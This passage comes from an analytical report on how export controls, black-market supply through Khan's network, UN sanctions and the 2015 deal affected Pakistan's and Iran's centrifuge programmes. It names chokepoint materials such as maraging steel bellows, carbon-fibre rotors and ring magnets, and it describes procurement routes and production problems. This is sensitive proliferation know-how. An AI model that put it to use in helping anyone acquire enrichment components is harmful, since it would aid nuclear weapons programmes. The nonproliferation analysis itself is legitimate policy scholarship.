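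Other writers stress that the suppliers acted too late. The National Security Archive calls the British appeal on inverters "too little, too late". It says the Dutch may have had the best chance to stop the program in 1975, when they already suspected Khan of spying. Once Khan left with the designs, refusing to sell Pakistan a part could only force it to learn to make the part itself.

That criticism and the American aims concern the same process, but over different periods. Learning to make a part delays a program at first, but afterwards suppliers can no longer withhold it. For inverters this worked out badly for the suppliers, because Pakistan learned quickly and the delay was probably short. The later purchases of steel and magnets suggest that Pakistan did not learn to make everything, perhaps because it could still find sellers.

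Hibbs, reviewing three books that suggest earlier action could have stopped Pakistan altogether, is not persuaded. The United States shut down secret nuclear work in Taiwan and South Korea in the 1970s, but both depended entirely on the United States for their security. Pakistan did not, and it could turn to China. A government analyst told Hibbs that "no firm analysis" supported the belief that cutting off aid would have stopped the program. The same analyst answered "Maybe" when asked whether Washington could have slowed the purchases.

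Kemp puts more of the blame on Khan. In his chapter for Sokolski, he argues that the stolen drawings were for an advanced centrifuge that was hard to make, and that they lacked the manufacturing specifications that would have shown how hard. Pakistan had to make so many compromises that it lost the advantages of the advanced design and ended up with a centrifuge that performed worse than those independent programs usually developed. Kemp therefore thinks Pakistan would probably have made faster progress by itself. The National Security Archive supports part of this account, noting that Pakistan had not obtained the Dutch designs that kept centrifuges from vibrating too much and crashing, and that Khan's team had to solve the problem themselves. A short centrifuge would have avoided much of this vibration.

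The drawings may not have been a net loss. Pakistan took about seven years under Khan, while the American forecast of 1964 had allowed about nine for a country with little industry, even with American knowledge and foreign advisers. The theft also gave Pakistan the list of suppliers, which a team working alone would have lacked. And Kemp relies partly on statements by the program's former head and its chief scientist, who may not have been neutral about Khan's contribution. A reviewer of Ahmed describes a history of "intense bureaucratic and interpersonal rivalries".

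Those rivalries may also have slowed the program. Jacques Hymans, a political scientist, argues in *Achieving Nuclear Ambitions* (2012) that leaders who interfere with their scientists tend to delay their own weapons programs. Clary, also a political scientist, cites Hymans's pages on Pakistan alongside Kemp's. If Hymans's general argument holds for Pakistan, the drawings and the refusals don't fully explain the lost time, and a simpler centrifuge might also have taken longer than Kemp supposes.

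The effects of Khan's designs and of the export refusals on Pakistan's progress can't be separated completely. France's refusal to supply bellows could delay Pakistan only because those designs, unlike the short Soviet type, needed them. Any time Pakistan lost waiting for bellows was therefore partly due to its choice of designs.

Kemp writes that governments used their early discovery of the program to hamper its purchases, which delayed it but did not reverse it. Two years is probably near the upper limit for the delay the refusals caused, because Khan's engineers were also struggling with a difficult machine and would have lost some of that time even if they had had every part.

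### Buying abroad decades later

By the late 1990s Khan was selling centrifuge technology to Iran and Libya, but Pakistan was still buying equipment abroad. Albright and colleagues used satellite images up to January 2018 to follow the construction of a large new building at Kahuta, which they think is probably a centrifuge plant. Such a plant would need a lot of equipment that Pakistan does not make, and government sources told them that Pakistan had acquired many of the goods from other countries. A European official said in late 2016 that Pakistan had made more illicit nuclear purchases than either Iran or North Korea.

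Pakistan has also announced an enrichment plant for reactor fuel, which may or may not be the one at Kahuta. According to budget papers that Albright and colleagues examined, it was to cost about $128 million, about 39 percent of it in foreign currency. They think this share may be for goods and technology from abroad. Those imports could include ordinary industrial equipment, so the share does not measure how many centrifuge parts Pakistan still imports.

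By then Pakistan no longer depended on Khan's drawings. Olli Heinonen, a former deputy head of the IAEA who had long discussions with Pakistani engineers, told Albright and colleagues that the engineers had more than thirty years of experience with their own materials and modified Urenco designs. Pakistan's newest centrifuges are probably largely its own work, although it still seeks some of what it needs to build and run them from other countries.

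The officially announced plant was due to open in June 2018, but the government later postponed the opening to June 2022. By mid-2017 it had spent only about 11 percent of the plant's budget. Albright and colleagues suggest that Pakistan may build slowly because it needs so much outside help, which other countries' export rules make hard to get. But the government also made large cuts to its atomic energy commission's budget in 2017, which could explain the slow progress just as well.

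## Iran's first centrifuge: bellows and magnets, 1985 to 2006

Iran began with the same stolen design as Pakistan but took much longer to make it work. Pakistan had working centrifuges about two years after Khan took over its project. Iran bought drawings of the P-1 centrifuge in 1987 but did not test one successfully until the late 1990s. It first enriched uranium in a full-sized cascade in April 2006.

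Most of the evidence comes from the IAEA, which began to investigate after an Iranian exile group revealed a secret enrichment plant at Natanz, in central Iran, in August 2002. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement in the Islamic Republic of Iran* (2003) sets out what Iran had told inspectors by November 2003. Further reports under the same title followed in February, June and November 2004. The IAEA's *Implementation of the NPT Safeguards Agreement and relevant provisions of Security Council* (2007) gives the fullest account of Iran's purchases.

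Iran at first told inspectors that it had started its centrifuge work in 1997 and used only published information. The IAEA's experts thought this impossible, and in August 2003 Iran admitted that it had chosen centrifuges in 1985 and received foreign drawings around 1987. The IAEA later found the revised account broadly consistent with purchasing records and interviews with members of Khan's network. The early years remain the least certain because Iran provided few documents from them.

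### Khan's two sales

Iran went to the black market after failing to buy openly. In the mid-1980s it sought help from Argentina, France, Germany and Spain to finish its power reactor at Bushehr, and tried to buy research reactors from four countries, but all these attempts failed. China supplied technology for converting uranium, but Iran told the IAEA that it could get nothing else for making nuclear fuel and so decided to buy enrichment technology secretly.

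In 1987 Khan's network gave Iran a one-page handwritten offer of a dismantled P-1 centrifuge, drawings for a complete plant and materials for 2,000 machines. The head of the Atomic Energy Organization of Iran wrote to the prime minister about the purchase on 28 February, and the prime minister endorsed it five days later. Iran says it bought only drawings and some parts of two dismantled centrifuges. Iran Watch's *A History of Iran's Nuclear Program* (2023) adds that Iran used the offer as a shopping list and bought other items elsewhere. *Beyond the IR-1* (Voûte and Lincy, 2021) reports that the P-1 designs in this first sale were incomplete.

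The second sale was much larger. In March 1994 and July 1996 the network delivered parts for 500 centrifuges and a duplicate set of P-1 drawings. The IAEA concluded that Libya had originally ordered most of these goods. Albright and Hinderstein write in *Unraveling the A. Q. Khan and Future Proliferation Networks* that the 500 machines were either retired from Pakistan's program or made under contract for the network. Pakistan was installing P-2s at the time, so it probably had old P-1s to spare.

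Many of the P-1 parts were poor. Members of the network confirmed to the IAEA that they had given Iran drawings of the P-2 in 1996 to compensate, and the network sent replacement bellows in 1997. Iranian officials met the network 13 times between 1994 and 1999 and asked it technical questions. Western intelligence agencies suspected by the early 1990s that Pakistan was helping Iran, but, according to Albright and Hinderstein, their governments did little about it.

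### From the first drawings to the pilot plant

Iran says it assigned only three researchers to the P-1 between 1987 and 1993. They tried to understand how the machine behaved, assemble it and make parts for it, without asking Khan's network for help. Centrifuges crashed often, and Iran blamed poor components. In a report covering 1995, the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency judged that Iran's "rudimentary program" had met with "limited success so far" (quoted in the Congressional Research Service's *Iran’s Nuclear Program*).

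Between 1993 and 1999 Iran still had trouble making parts and building reliable machines. It assigned more people after 1997, and around 1998 a university in Tehran began additional studies. In 1998 Iran ran centrifuges with xenon, an inert gas, and in 1999 it used uranium gas for the first time. By 2002 it had fed uranium into as many as 19 machines at a Kalaye Electric Company workshop in Tehran and enriched it to 1.2 percent.

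These tests were enough for Iran to commit to a very large plant. In 2001 it began building two facilities at Natanz, a pilot plant for about 1,000 centrifuges and a main plant for more than 50,000. It fed uranium gas into the first centrifuge at the pilot plant in June 2003 and into a ten-machine cascade in August. By October its engineers were finishing a cascade of 164 machines, the size Iran later used as its standard unit.

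### Which parts Iran made for itself

Iran told inspectors that it became able to make all the components of the P-1 between 1997 and 2002, but this claim did not cover the materials. As Iran prepared to build Natanz, it bought maraging steel, high-strength aluminium and vacuum equipment abroad. It made the resulting centrifuge, the IR-1, largely from foreign metal. Voûte and Lincy also list machine tools and balancing machines among the early imports.

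| Item | Supply from abroad | Production in Iran |
|---|---|---|
| Bellows | Khan's network, in the 1994–96 shipments, with replacements in 1997 | Began between 1997 and 2002, by Iran's account |
| Maraging steel for bellows | Bought from about the late 1990s | No evidence of usable production by 2006 |
| Rotor tubes | Probably in the 1994–96 shipments | Began between 1997 and 2002, by Iran's account |
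| High-strength aluminium for rotor tubes | Bought from about the late 1990s | Unclear |
| Ring magnets | Possibly in the 1994–96 shipments | Included in Iran's general claim, but without separate evidence |

The IAEA's count of rotors supports Iran's claim about bellows. By October 2004, Iran had assembled 1,274 rotors at Natanz. Khan's network had supplied parts for 500, so Iran must have obtained bellows for at least 770 more. Iran more likely made these bellows than bought them from a seller whom inspectors never identified, because inspectors visited the Iranian workshops that made P-1 components and reviewed their contracts. Most of the workshops belonged to the country's military industry.

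In June 2004 the IAEA reported that its inspectors had sealed Iran's stocks of maraging steel and high-strength aluminium, along with tools for shaping some of the main components. By then a supplier would have achieved little by refusing to sell Iran finished bellows, but could still have stopped production by refusing to sell the steel, once the stock ran out.

The magnets are harder to trace, because these IAEA reports discuss them only in connection with the P-2. The parts for 500 machines may not have included magnets. Iran declared importing about 2,000 components and some subassemblies between 1985 and 1997. Albright and Hinderstein estimate that a centrifuge has roughly a hundred different components, so 500 complete sets would have contained about 50,000. Either Iran counted only the most important parts, or the shipments lacked many of the others.

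There is also some reason to doubt that Iran was making its own magnets. In 2002 a private contractor began work on a modified P-2 for the Atomic Energy Organization. He told the IAEA that he could get nearly everything he needed in Iran except magnets, bearings and oils. He bought 150 magnets abroad and tried to order tens of thousands more, but the suppliers cancelled the orders. If an Iranian workshop had been making good ring magnets for the IR-1, he would probably have asked it to supply him, although the P-2 may need a different kind.

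Wherever its magnets came from, Iran had enough to install 2,952 IR-1s in its main plant by November 2007, each of which needed one. Khan's network may have helped, since it had access to workshops in Turkey that assembled ring magnets from imported parts for its Libyan customers. It is reasonably clear by what date Iran no longer needed to import bellows, but nobody has published such a date for magnets. The IR-1 therefore provides little evidence of how long an embargo on magnets would have delayed Iran.

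### Why the first machine took so long

Iran took about eleven years to go from its first drawings to its first test with xenon, compared with Kemp's average of 25 months for independent programs.

The centrifuge itself held up the program, not a shortage of uranium gas. China supplied Iran with 1,000 kg of the gas in 1991, but Iran put none of it into a centrifuge until 1999.

Refused sales had some effect, mostly indirect. The IAEA's account of the years before 1999 mentions no blocked shipment of P-1 parts comparable to the bellows that France stopped on their way to Pakistan. The clearest refusal involved a whole enrichment plant. According to Iran Watch, a 1995 agreement with Russia included the possible supply of one, but Russia never delivered it because of American pressure. The plant might have given Iran enriched uranium years earlier, though probably under inspection.

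Controls also limited Iran's choice of sellers. If Iran could have ordered bellows from an established European manufacturer, it would have had less reason to accept Khan's. Export controls therefore caused some of the delay from bad parts, even though no government refused a particular order. Voûte and Lincy say that trade restrictions slowed Iran's centrifuge development but do not estimate by how much.

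The poor quality of the parts Iran bought is the best-documented difficulty, since both Iran and the sellers described it. But it can't explain the whole delay, because the large shipments began only in 1994, seven years after Iran got the drawings. In the late 1990s Iran was also still struggling with parts it made itself, though those may have been bad too, because its workshops were new to the job.

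The P-1 was also a difficult design. Kemp argues that Khan's drawings committed Pakistan to a needlessly hard machine, and his argument applies at least as well to Iran, which had fewer people to solve the problems. But Pakistan got its centrifuges working in about a fifth of the time, so the design alone can't explain Iran's delay. Pakistan had Khan himself, who had seen such machines at Urenco, while Iran at first had only his incomplete drawings.

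Weak management probably accounts for much of the difference. By 1993 Iran's three researchers had put in about 18 person-years, roughly what the American team of 1960 had needed to run a cascade. Yet Iran still had no reliable machine, even though it had drawings of a proven design. Its researchers were therefore few and also unusually unproductive, perhaps because they lacked experience, good workshops or support from their superiors. Iran may have understated the number of people involved, but a larger team would mean that productivity was even lower.

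Iranian officials told the IAEA that shortages of skilled staff and changes in the Atomic Energy Organization's management had kept them from working on the P-2 drawings for years. The IAEA was not satisfied with this explanation and suspected that Iran might be hiding earlier work. Iran's war with Iraq, which lasted until 1988, also used up money and damaged nuclear sites, but it can explain the delay only in the first year or so after the purchase.

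Iran made progress soon after 1997, when it received better bellows and assigned more staff, and a university joined the work. At about the same time, according to Iran Watch, senior officials approved a secret plan to build five nuclear weapons by 2004, which presumably made enriched uranium more urgent. Because these changes coincided, it isn't possible to tell which mattered most. Once Iran made a serious effort, from 1997, it needed only a year or two to get a centrifuge working, though it had ten years of experience by then. An estimate of delay that starts in 1985 therefore includes a long period in which Iran was hardly trying.

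Albright and Hinderstein believe that Iran would probably not have mastered centrifuges without Khan's network. Iran made little progress alone in the first six years, which supports their view. But it was working on Khan's design, and nobody knows how three researchers would have fared with a short centrifuge that had no bellows. A better-staffed program might have managed without Khan, as others had, but the program Iran ran in 1993 showed no sign that it could have done so soon.

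### The suspension of 2003 to 2005

The next delay was political and is much easier to date. In October 2003, under pressure from the IAEA's board, Iran agreed with Britain, France and Germany to suspend enrichment. On 12 November it shut down the centrifuges in the pilot plant's cascade hall, just as it was finishing its first 164-machine cascade.

At first the suspension did not cover the manufacture of centrifuges. Iran had produced about 800 before November 2003, according to the IAEA, and assembled about 120 more by mid-January. In February 2004 it promised to stop making parts as well, but three private workshops continued, complaining that the Atomic Energy Organization had not compensated them for lost contracts. Iran openly resumed assembly at the end of June, after another critical resolution by the IAEA's board. A second agreement with the three European governments, in November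 2004, covered making and importing parts and all work on uranium conversion.

The arrangement collapsed after the board found Iran in breach of its safeguards obligations in September 2005. Iran was testing cascades of 10 and 20 machines by February 2006. It completed the 164-machine cascade in March and announced in April that it had enriched uranium to 3.6 percent, high enough for reactor fuel.

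The pilot cascade was thus about 28 months late. The suspension caused nearly all of that delay. In October 2003 Iran already had the machines and was close to connecting them. It also had enough gas, because the material China supplied in 1991 would have kept one such cascade running for about three years at the IR-1's usual output.

The suspension's effect on the main plant is less certain, but it may have delayed the plant by somewhat less than two years. Iran had planned to start installing centrifuges there in early 2005 and had two cascades in place by early 2007, which suggests a delay of about two years. But the program was already behind schedule when the suspension began, so the main plant would probably have started late anyway. Iran had expected to fill the pilot plant with about 1,000 machines by the end of 2003, and in October of that year it was still working on the first 164.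 It was also still testing its conversion plant, which had produced only about 40 kg of uranium gas by June 2004.

Iran also used part of the suspension to prepare. The 1,274 rotors it had assembled by October 2004 were enough for seven cascades, which helped it expand quickly once it resumed. Roughly two years of the delay before Iran's first large cascades came from diplomacy rather than export controls.

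### The machine Iran had by 2006

By 2006 Iran had a centrifuge it could make by the thousands. It had installed 18 cascades in the main plant by November 2007, although the IAEA found that it was feeding them less uranium than expected for a plant of that design.

The IR-1 performed poorly for a machine so hard to build. The Iran Primer puts its output at 0.8 SWU a year. That is about as much as Urenco's early short centrifuges produced, and they had no bellows. Each IR-1 needed several bellows, and Iran still had to get the maraging steel for them from abroad.

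## Iran under sanctions: steel shortages and carbon-fibre rotors, 2002 to 2015

In December 2006, while Iran still depended on foreign steel for its bellows, the UN Security Council banned all states from supplying its enrichment program. Iran meanwhile developed new centrifuges that used carbon fibre in place of most of the steel. These years are the closest the record comes to a test of a single chokepoint, though an imperfect one, because the sanctions covered many other goods and sabotage damaged Iran's main plant in the same period.

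### A rotor without bellows

Iran began to change materials before the sanctions. Khan's network had given it drawings of the P-2 centrifuge, which originally used maraging steel for both the rotor tubes and the bellows. In 2002 the private contractor adapting the design decided that Iran could not make such steel cylinders. He chose a shorter carbon-fibre rotor, which needed no bellows, according to the *Final report of the Panel of Experts established pursuant to resolution 1929* (2012), by the panel the UN Security Council appointed to monitor the sanctions.

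According to the contractor, Iran lacked the skill to make the parts. It was already buying maraging steel for the IR-1, so a steel shortage probably did not force the change. Export controls may still have contributed, because Iran could not buy the finished rotors it was unable to make.

Iran first told inspectors that the contractor's project had made all its parts at a private workshop in Tehran. In 2004 it admitted to the IAEA that it had imported some magnets from Asia and that a workshop on a military site had made the rotors. The contractor had also tried to buy more, without success, and had asked a European middleman about 4,000 magnets. He mentioned larger orders to come, but said he did so only to interest the seller. The IAEA asked Iran why a small research project would need so many magnets.

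Iran told the IAEA that the project had made and tested only a few rotors before it stopped in 2003. It also said that buying the foreign parts, making the rest and running the tests had taken less than a year, which the agency's experts doubted was possible. If they were right, Iran started on carbon fibre before 2002 and took longer to master it than the dates it gave suggest.

### The sanctions of 2006 to 2010

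The Security Council passed four sanctions resolutions on Iran between 2006 and 2010. They banned supplies for its enrichment and missile programs, froze the assets of firms and officials, and restricted travel and finance. The last, Resolution 1929 of June 2010, covered nearly everything on the Nuclear Suppliers Group's two lists, plus any other item that a government thought could contribute to enrichment. Every UN member therefore had to apply a catch-all control to Iran. The United States had no such rule to invoke when it tried to stop sales to Pakistan around 1980.

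Enforcement was uneven. By January 2011, 75 percent of states had not told the Security Council how they were carrying out Resolution 1929, according to the UN Panel of Experts (2011). Some of these states had little trade with Iran and probably nothing to report, so the figure overstates the gap in enforcement.

The panel also listed ten "choke point" items that Iran's centrifuge program needed, many of which were hard for Iran to make. They included maraging steel, carbon fibre, high-strength aluminium, ring magnets, inverters and the machines that form rotor tubes. Ring magnets were not on the control lists, so governments had to use catch-all controls to block them. An official of the Zangger Committee told the panel that 90 percent of Iran's purchases fell below the lists' thresholds. The panel concluded that sanctions were slowing the program but had not changed the leadership's decision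 to continue it.

### Designs that needed less steel

Between 2008 and 2013 Iran tested several centrifuges that reduced its need for steel bellows. The details in this table come mainly from Voûte and Lincy.

| Centrifuge | Rotor tubes | Bellows | Estimated output per year |
|---|---|---|---|
| IR-1 | Aluminium | Several, of maraging steel | 0.8 SWU |
| IR-2 and IR-3 | One, of carbon fibre | None | Unclear |
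| IR-2m | Two, of carbon fibre | One, of maraging steel | 3 to 4 SWU |
| IR-4 | Two, of carbon fibre | One, of carbon fibre | 3 to 4 SWU |

The IR-2 and IR-3, which Iran began testing in early 2008, followed the contractor's idea of a single short rotor. Such a machine is less likely to tear itself apart than a long one, but it should produce only about half as much as one with two such tubes spinning at the same speed.

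The short design did not free Iran from foreign suppliers either. The Institute for Science and International Security (ISIS 2008), a research group in Washington, pointed out that Iran would have to buy magnets and carbon fibre abroad to build IR-2s in large numbers. Iran never ran either model in a cascade of more than about ten machines during these years, and it had dropped the IR-2 by 2010. An embargo on bellows could not affect the IR-2, which had none, but the designs Iran chose instead needed them. The most likely reason for the change is that Iran wanted the extra output.

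The IR-2m still needs maraging steel for its one bellows, but far less than the IR-1 for the same amount of enrichment. Each IR-2m enriches as much as four or five IR-1s, so Iran needed roughly a tenth as many steel bellows for a given output, though each bellows presumably takes more steel because the IR-2m is wider. A steel shortage that would cripple a plant full of IR-1s might therefore hardly affect one full of IR-2ms.

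Poor materials may have reduced the IR-2m's output. The Arms Control Association's *Iran Installs Advanced Centrifuges* reports former IAEA official Olli Heinonen's view that the machine could at best be six times as efficient as the IR-1. He thought three or four times was more realistic, because sanctions had probably kept Iran from getting the best materials. On those figures, Iran lost between a third and a half of the machine's potential efficiency. But centrifuges often perform worse in a plant than on paper, and the IR-1, which contains no carbon fibre, fell even further short of Iran's claims for it.

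The IR-4 eliminated the steel bellows. It is about as tall as the IR-2m and has a similar estimated output, but Iran seems to have had trouble making it work. Iran filled a test cascade with 164 IR-2ms in the autumn of 2011 but did not fill one with 164 IR-4s until November 2013. The UN Panel of Experts suggested in 2012 that a centrifuge with two critical components made of carbon fibre might be hard to operate. It added that flaws in design or manufacture, or a shortage of some other material, could also explain the slow progress.

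### How much the steel shortage mattered

The main evidence that Iran ran short of maraging steel is Albright and Walrond's *Performance of the IR-1 Centrifuge at Natanz* (2011). Experts close to the IAEA had told them that sanctions had left Iran without enough steel for IR-1 bellows, "sharply limiting" the number of machines it could make. They thought it unlikely that Iran would ever build tens of thousands of IR-1s.

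The number of centrifuges Iran installed is a rough check on this claim. The counts below come from Albright and Walrond, the UN Panel of Experts, Voûte and Lincy, the Arms Control Association, the IAEA's 2007 report, and Sanger and Broad's *Iran is Said to Move to New Machines for Making Nuclear Fuel* (2013). The counts do not all cover the same plants.

| Date | IR-1s | Carbon-fibre machines |
|---|---|---|
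| November 2007 | 2,952 in the main plant | None in the main plant |
| 2008 | Rising steadily | First IR-2s and IR-3s under test |
| November 2009 | Almost 9,000 in the main plant | First IR-2ms and IR-4s under test |
| 2010 | Fewer than in November 2009 | Small-scale tests |
| October 2011 | About 8,000 in the main plant | One full test cascade of IR-2ms |
| February 2012 | About 9,500 running at three plants | Still only one full cascade of IR-2ms |
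| February 2013 | 2,255 more at Natanz, besides about 2,800 at Fordow | Installation of the first 180 IR-2ms in the main plant under way |
| November 2013 | More than 18,000 at all sites | About 1,000 IR-2ms in the main plant, none enriching |

The number of IR-1s did not grow from late 2009 to late 2011, which is what we would expect if Iran was short of parts. By February 2012 Iran had also installed 6,177 empty casings in the main plant and 2,088 at Fordow, its second enrichment site. Casings are the stationary outer shells in which the rotors spin, and they are easier to make than rotors, so Iran may have been waiting for rotors or bellows. It may also have chosen to install the casings first.

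Other evidence suggests that a lack of new machines was not Iran's main difficulty. The IAEA (2011) reported that in November 2011 Iran was feeding uranium into only 37 of the 54 cascades at its main plant. Albright and Walrond calculate that average output per centrifuge fell from about 0.92 SWU a year in early 2010 to 0.74 in August 2011, so Iran needed more centrifuges to produce the same amount of enriched uranium. They suggest ageing machines, sabotage and poor manufacture as possible causes. They do not list a shortage of steel for replacements, though it could have made the problem worse. Monthly production of enriched uranium still rose.

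Any steel shortage in 2011 did not last. Iran added more than 8,000 IR-1s between February 2012 and November 2013, about as many as it needed to fill all the empty casings. That was some 400 machines a month, compared with about 250 a month between 2007 and 2009, before anyone reported a shortage. Each machine needed several steel bellows, so Iran must either have found enough steel for tens of thousands of bellows or have made many of them earlier and stored them.

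It isn't clear where the steel came from. The UN Panel of Experts (2013) mentions an American report of a case of people shipping or trying to ship centrifuge materials, including maraging steel, to Iran. Voûte and Lincy write that several Iranian organisations were running production lines for the steel by 2021, but do not say when production began.

The steel shortage therefore delayed the growth of Iran's IR-1 plants by at most two years, the length of the pause. The actual delay was probably shorter, because sabotage also reduced the number of machines and Iran was not using all those it had. Albright and Walrond's forecast was still partly right. Iran stopped at about 18,000 IR-1s, far short of the 50,000 it had once planned for the main plant, although by then it was also turning to better machines.

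### Carbon fibre as the new chokepoint

The IR-2m and IR-4 centrifuges made Iran less dependent on steel and more dependent on high-grade carbon fibre. In August 2011 Iran's defence minister, Ahmad Vahidi, opened what he described as a production line for the material. The Iran Times reported that he said foreign restrictions had caused a "bottleneck" in making advanced defence systems, but he did not mention centrifuges. Some observers suspected that the announcement was a ruse to make smuggling easier, since suppliers might be less careful if they thought Iran no longer needed to import fibre.

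The UN Panel of Experts never visited the carbon-fibre plant. It showed two independent industry experts a video tour, a few minutes long, from a media report. The fibres seemed to be twisting and breaking, the furnaces looked about thirty years old, and the experts judged the product unsuitable for Iran's centrifuges. A short video is weak evidence about a factory, and Iran might have had a better plant that it did not show. But its attempts to buy fibre suggest that it had no better plant. One government told the panel that Iran had tried to buy two tons of high-grade fibre, and in 2012 a subsidiary of a leading producer received suspicious enquiries for several tons more.

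Buyers on the black market also risked getting bad material. The UN Panel of Experts investigated 28 boxes of carbon fibre that Bahrain had seized on their way to Iran and found signs that the fibre might be counterfeit. If a program unknowingly made rotors from bad fibre, breakages could delay it by months.

Carbon fibre was not an ideal chokepoint, because aircraft and car makers use a great deal of it. Producers had expanded to meet their growing demand, and by 2012 there were surpluses for sale. The UN Panel of Experts also noted that the international customs code for carbon fibre did not distinguish high grades from low ones, so a customs officer could not tell from the code whether a shipment contained a controlled grade.

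In September 2011 Iran had about 300 advanced centrifuges, but Fitzpatrick (2011), in *Assessing Iran’s Nuclear Program Without Exaggeration or Complacency*, doubted that it had the raw material to build large numbers of them. Kemp told the Arms Control Association in February 2013 that Iran clearly knew how to build an IR-2m, and that the main question was whether it could get the materials, particularly carbon fibre, to mass-produce them.

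Magnets may have been short as well. Physics Today's *Iran attempted large-scale purchase of banned centrifuge magnets* (2013) summarises evidence from the Institute for Science and International Security that Iran had tried to order 100,000 ring magnets from China about a year earlier. That would have been enough for 50,000 centrifuges, since each uses two in its bearing, one on the rotor and a fixed one above it. Outsiders did not know whether the order went through. In 2013 the UN Panel of Experts reported that Iran had sought ring magnets within the previous six months, so it had probably not received anywhere near 100,000.

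Iran installed its IR-2ms more slowly than its IR-1s. It had gone from one complete test cascade of IR-1s to 18 cascades in the main plant in about 20 months, but it installed only six cascades of IR-2ms in the 22 months after its first full one. It had planned 18 IR-2m cascades, about 3,000 machines, and by August 2013 it had prepared the floor for the other twelve. The empty positions suggest that Iran was short of rotors or the material for them. But the IR-2m was also newer and harder to build, and Iran was installing thousands of IR-1s at the same time.

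The New York Times, in a passage reprinted in *Eye on Iran* (2013), put the delay at "a half-decade" and wrote that sanctions and sabotage had made it worse. Iran took roughly five years to get from the first tests of the IR-2 to the first IR-2ms in the main plant. The half-decade therefore covers the whole development effort, and Iran would have needed part of that time even if it could have bought every material freely.

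### Whether the sanctions backfired

Two opposing accounts of the sanctions appeared in February 2013, just as Iran began to install the IR-2ms. Tirone (2013) argued in the Bloomberg report *Iran’s Nuclear-Technology Gains Suggest Sanctions Are Backfiring* that the embargoes had cut Iran off from aluminium and maraging steel but had pushed it to find its own solutions. According to Tirone, Iran could now build better equipment and might sell it to others.

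The experts Tirone quoted made the argument in different ways. Ferenc Dalnoki-Veress, a physicist, said a state forced to make its own parts learns more about the technology and can pass it on. Yousaf Butt, another physicist, accepted that sanctions had slowed Iran at first but said they had also made it self-sufficient in some key areas. Igor Khripunov, a former Soviet arms-control envoy, said Iran used to need finished products but now needed only simpler goods that it could upgrade itself. As examples of self-sufficiency, Tirone cited carbon fibre, a lubricant for centrifuges and a fuel plate for Tehran's research reactor.

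Albright and Stricker, in *Flawed Bloomberg Article on Iran Nuclear Sanctions*, replied that none of this showed that sanctions had backfired, citing the UN panel's poor opinion of Iran's carbon fibre. They found that the lubricant was a trademarked foreign product and that the website Bloomberg had linked to belonged to an Iranian trading company that imported its goods. They accepted that Iran could make reactor fuel but doubted that many countries would want to buy it. They added that the quoted experts had spoken only in general terms and that Iran was still trying to buy vacuum pumps, valves, maraging steel and carbon fibre abroad.

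They also wrote that sanctions were supposed to cause supply bottlenecks, inferior home-made parts, and "undesirable changes in the technical direction" of the program. They conceded that the strategy had not worked perfectly, since Iran was installing more IR-1s and planned to install IR-2ms. They called for stricter sanctions and better enforcement.

Albright and Stricker were right at the time about the goods themselves. In 2013 Iran was not self-sufficient in carbon fibre, which mattered most for the IR-2m, and it still was not in 2015, when it opened a second carbon-fibre plant. King's College London's *Iran's second 'carbon fibre production plant' revealed* (2015) assessed the new plant from pictures and video in the Iranian media. Like the first plant, the second seemed only to process a raw material that Iran probably still imported, and its fibre was probably of a lower grade than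 the centrifuges used.

Tirone was closer to the truth about where Iran was heading. In 2011 the UN Panel of Experts noted that Iran was increasingly seeking the technology and know-how to make controlled items at home, which supports Khripunov's point. By 2021, Voûte and Lincy thought the items on the panel's list were probably no longer chokepoints. Iran had by then enriched uranium in several kinds of advanced centrifuges. Voûte and Lincy mention no sales of centrifuges to other countries, so the fear of Iranian exports has not been confirmed so far.

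It is unclear whether sanctions caused this self-reliance. Iran claimed it could make every component of the P-1 by 2002, and the contractor chose carbon fibre in the same year, well before the first UN resolution. Voûte and Lincy say only that sanctions "may have contributed" to Iran's decision to make parts at home, along with the collapse of Khan's network and the attention that followed the discovery of Natanz. Older national export controls probably also encouraged Iran to make its own parts, but the Bloomberg report was not about them.

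Sanctions backfired only if Iran ended up with more enrichment capacity, or got it sooner, than it would have if it had been free to buy what it wanted. Home production alone would not show this. Up to 2013 it seems unlikely, because Iran would surely have installed its IR-2m centrifuges faster if it could have imported carbon fibre by the ton. The longer-term effect is harder to judge, because making its own parts protects Iran from a later embargo, to which it would have stayed vulnerable if it had kept importing.

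Albright and Stricker's claim about technical direction is the weakest part of their reply. The difficulty of making steel parts did push Iran toward carbon fibre, but Urenco's best centrifuges also use carbon fibre. The change slowed Iran for several years and left it with a machine four or five times as productive as the IR-1. Pakistan, by contrast, stayed with steel. Iran would probably have moved to carbon fibre eventually anyway, so controls can at most have brought the change forward.

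### The 2015 deal's limits on rotors and bellows

The number of IR-2ms stopped growing in 2013 for political reasons. That November, Iran and six world powers reached an interim agreement under which Iran installed no more centrifuges. The final deal, the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action of July 2015, limited Iran to enriching uranium with 5,060 IR-1s for ten years. Iran put its other centrifuges in storage, including about a thousand IR-2ms, and could take out IR-1s only to replace machines that failed. It could keep testing some advanced models as long as it did not accumulate enriched uranium from them.

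The deal also limited Iran to making rotors and other centrifuge parts for the plants and research that the deal allowed. Iran could not make new IR-1s until its stock of spares had fallen to 500. After eight years it could begin building limited numbers of two advanced models, but it could not add their rotors until ten years had passed.

Iran had to give the IAEA an inventory of all its rotor tubes and bellows and report any changes. It also had to declare the machines that made them, so that inspectors could monitor the equipment continuously. This monitoring was to last 20 years, twice as long as the limit on the number of working centrifuges.

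The negotiators thus concentrated on the same parts that suppliers had tried to withhold, but they relied on counting rotors at the workshop, which is as effective against home-made parts as against imported ones. This method requires the state's continued consent. Iran kept its winding machines and trained engineers, so it could start making rotors again if the deal broke down.

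## Iran after 2018: advanced centrifuges in quantity

In 2013 Iran had about 1,000 IR-2ms in its main plant at Natanz and empty positions for 2,000 more, probably because it was short of carbon fibre or finished rotors. By May 2025 it had installed about 14,600 advanced centrifuges and was leaving more than a quarter of them idle, so a shortage of materials can hardly have been holding it back. It is harder to say when the shortage ended, because Iran shut inspectors out of its centrifuge workshops in 2021 and outsiders do not know whether it made or imported its high-grade carbon fibre and steel.

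### Installation from 2018 to 2025

The United States left the 2015 deal in May 2018. Iran began to abandon the deal's limits a year later, and its stock of installed advanced centrifuges started to grow that autumn. Nearly all the growth came from the IR-2m, the IR-4 and a newer model, the IR-6. The Institute for Science and International Security's *A Comprehensive Survey of Iran's Advanced Centrifuges* (2021) gives their output per machine in a full cascade as about 3.67, 3.3 and 5.25 SWU a year, respectively.

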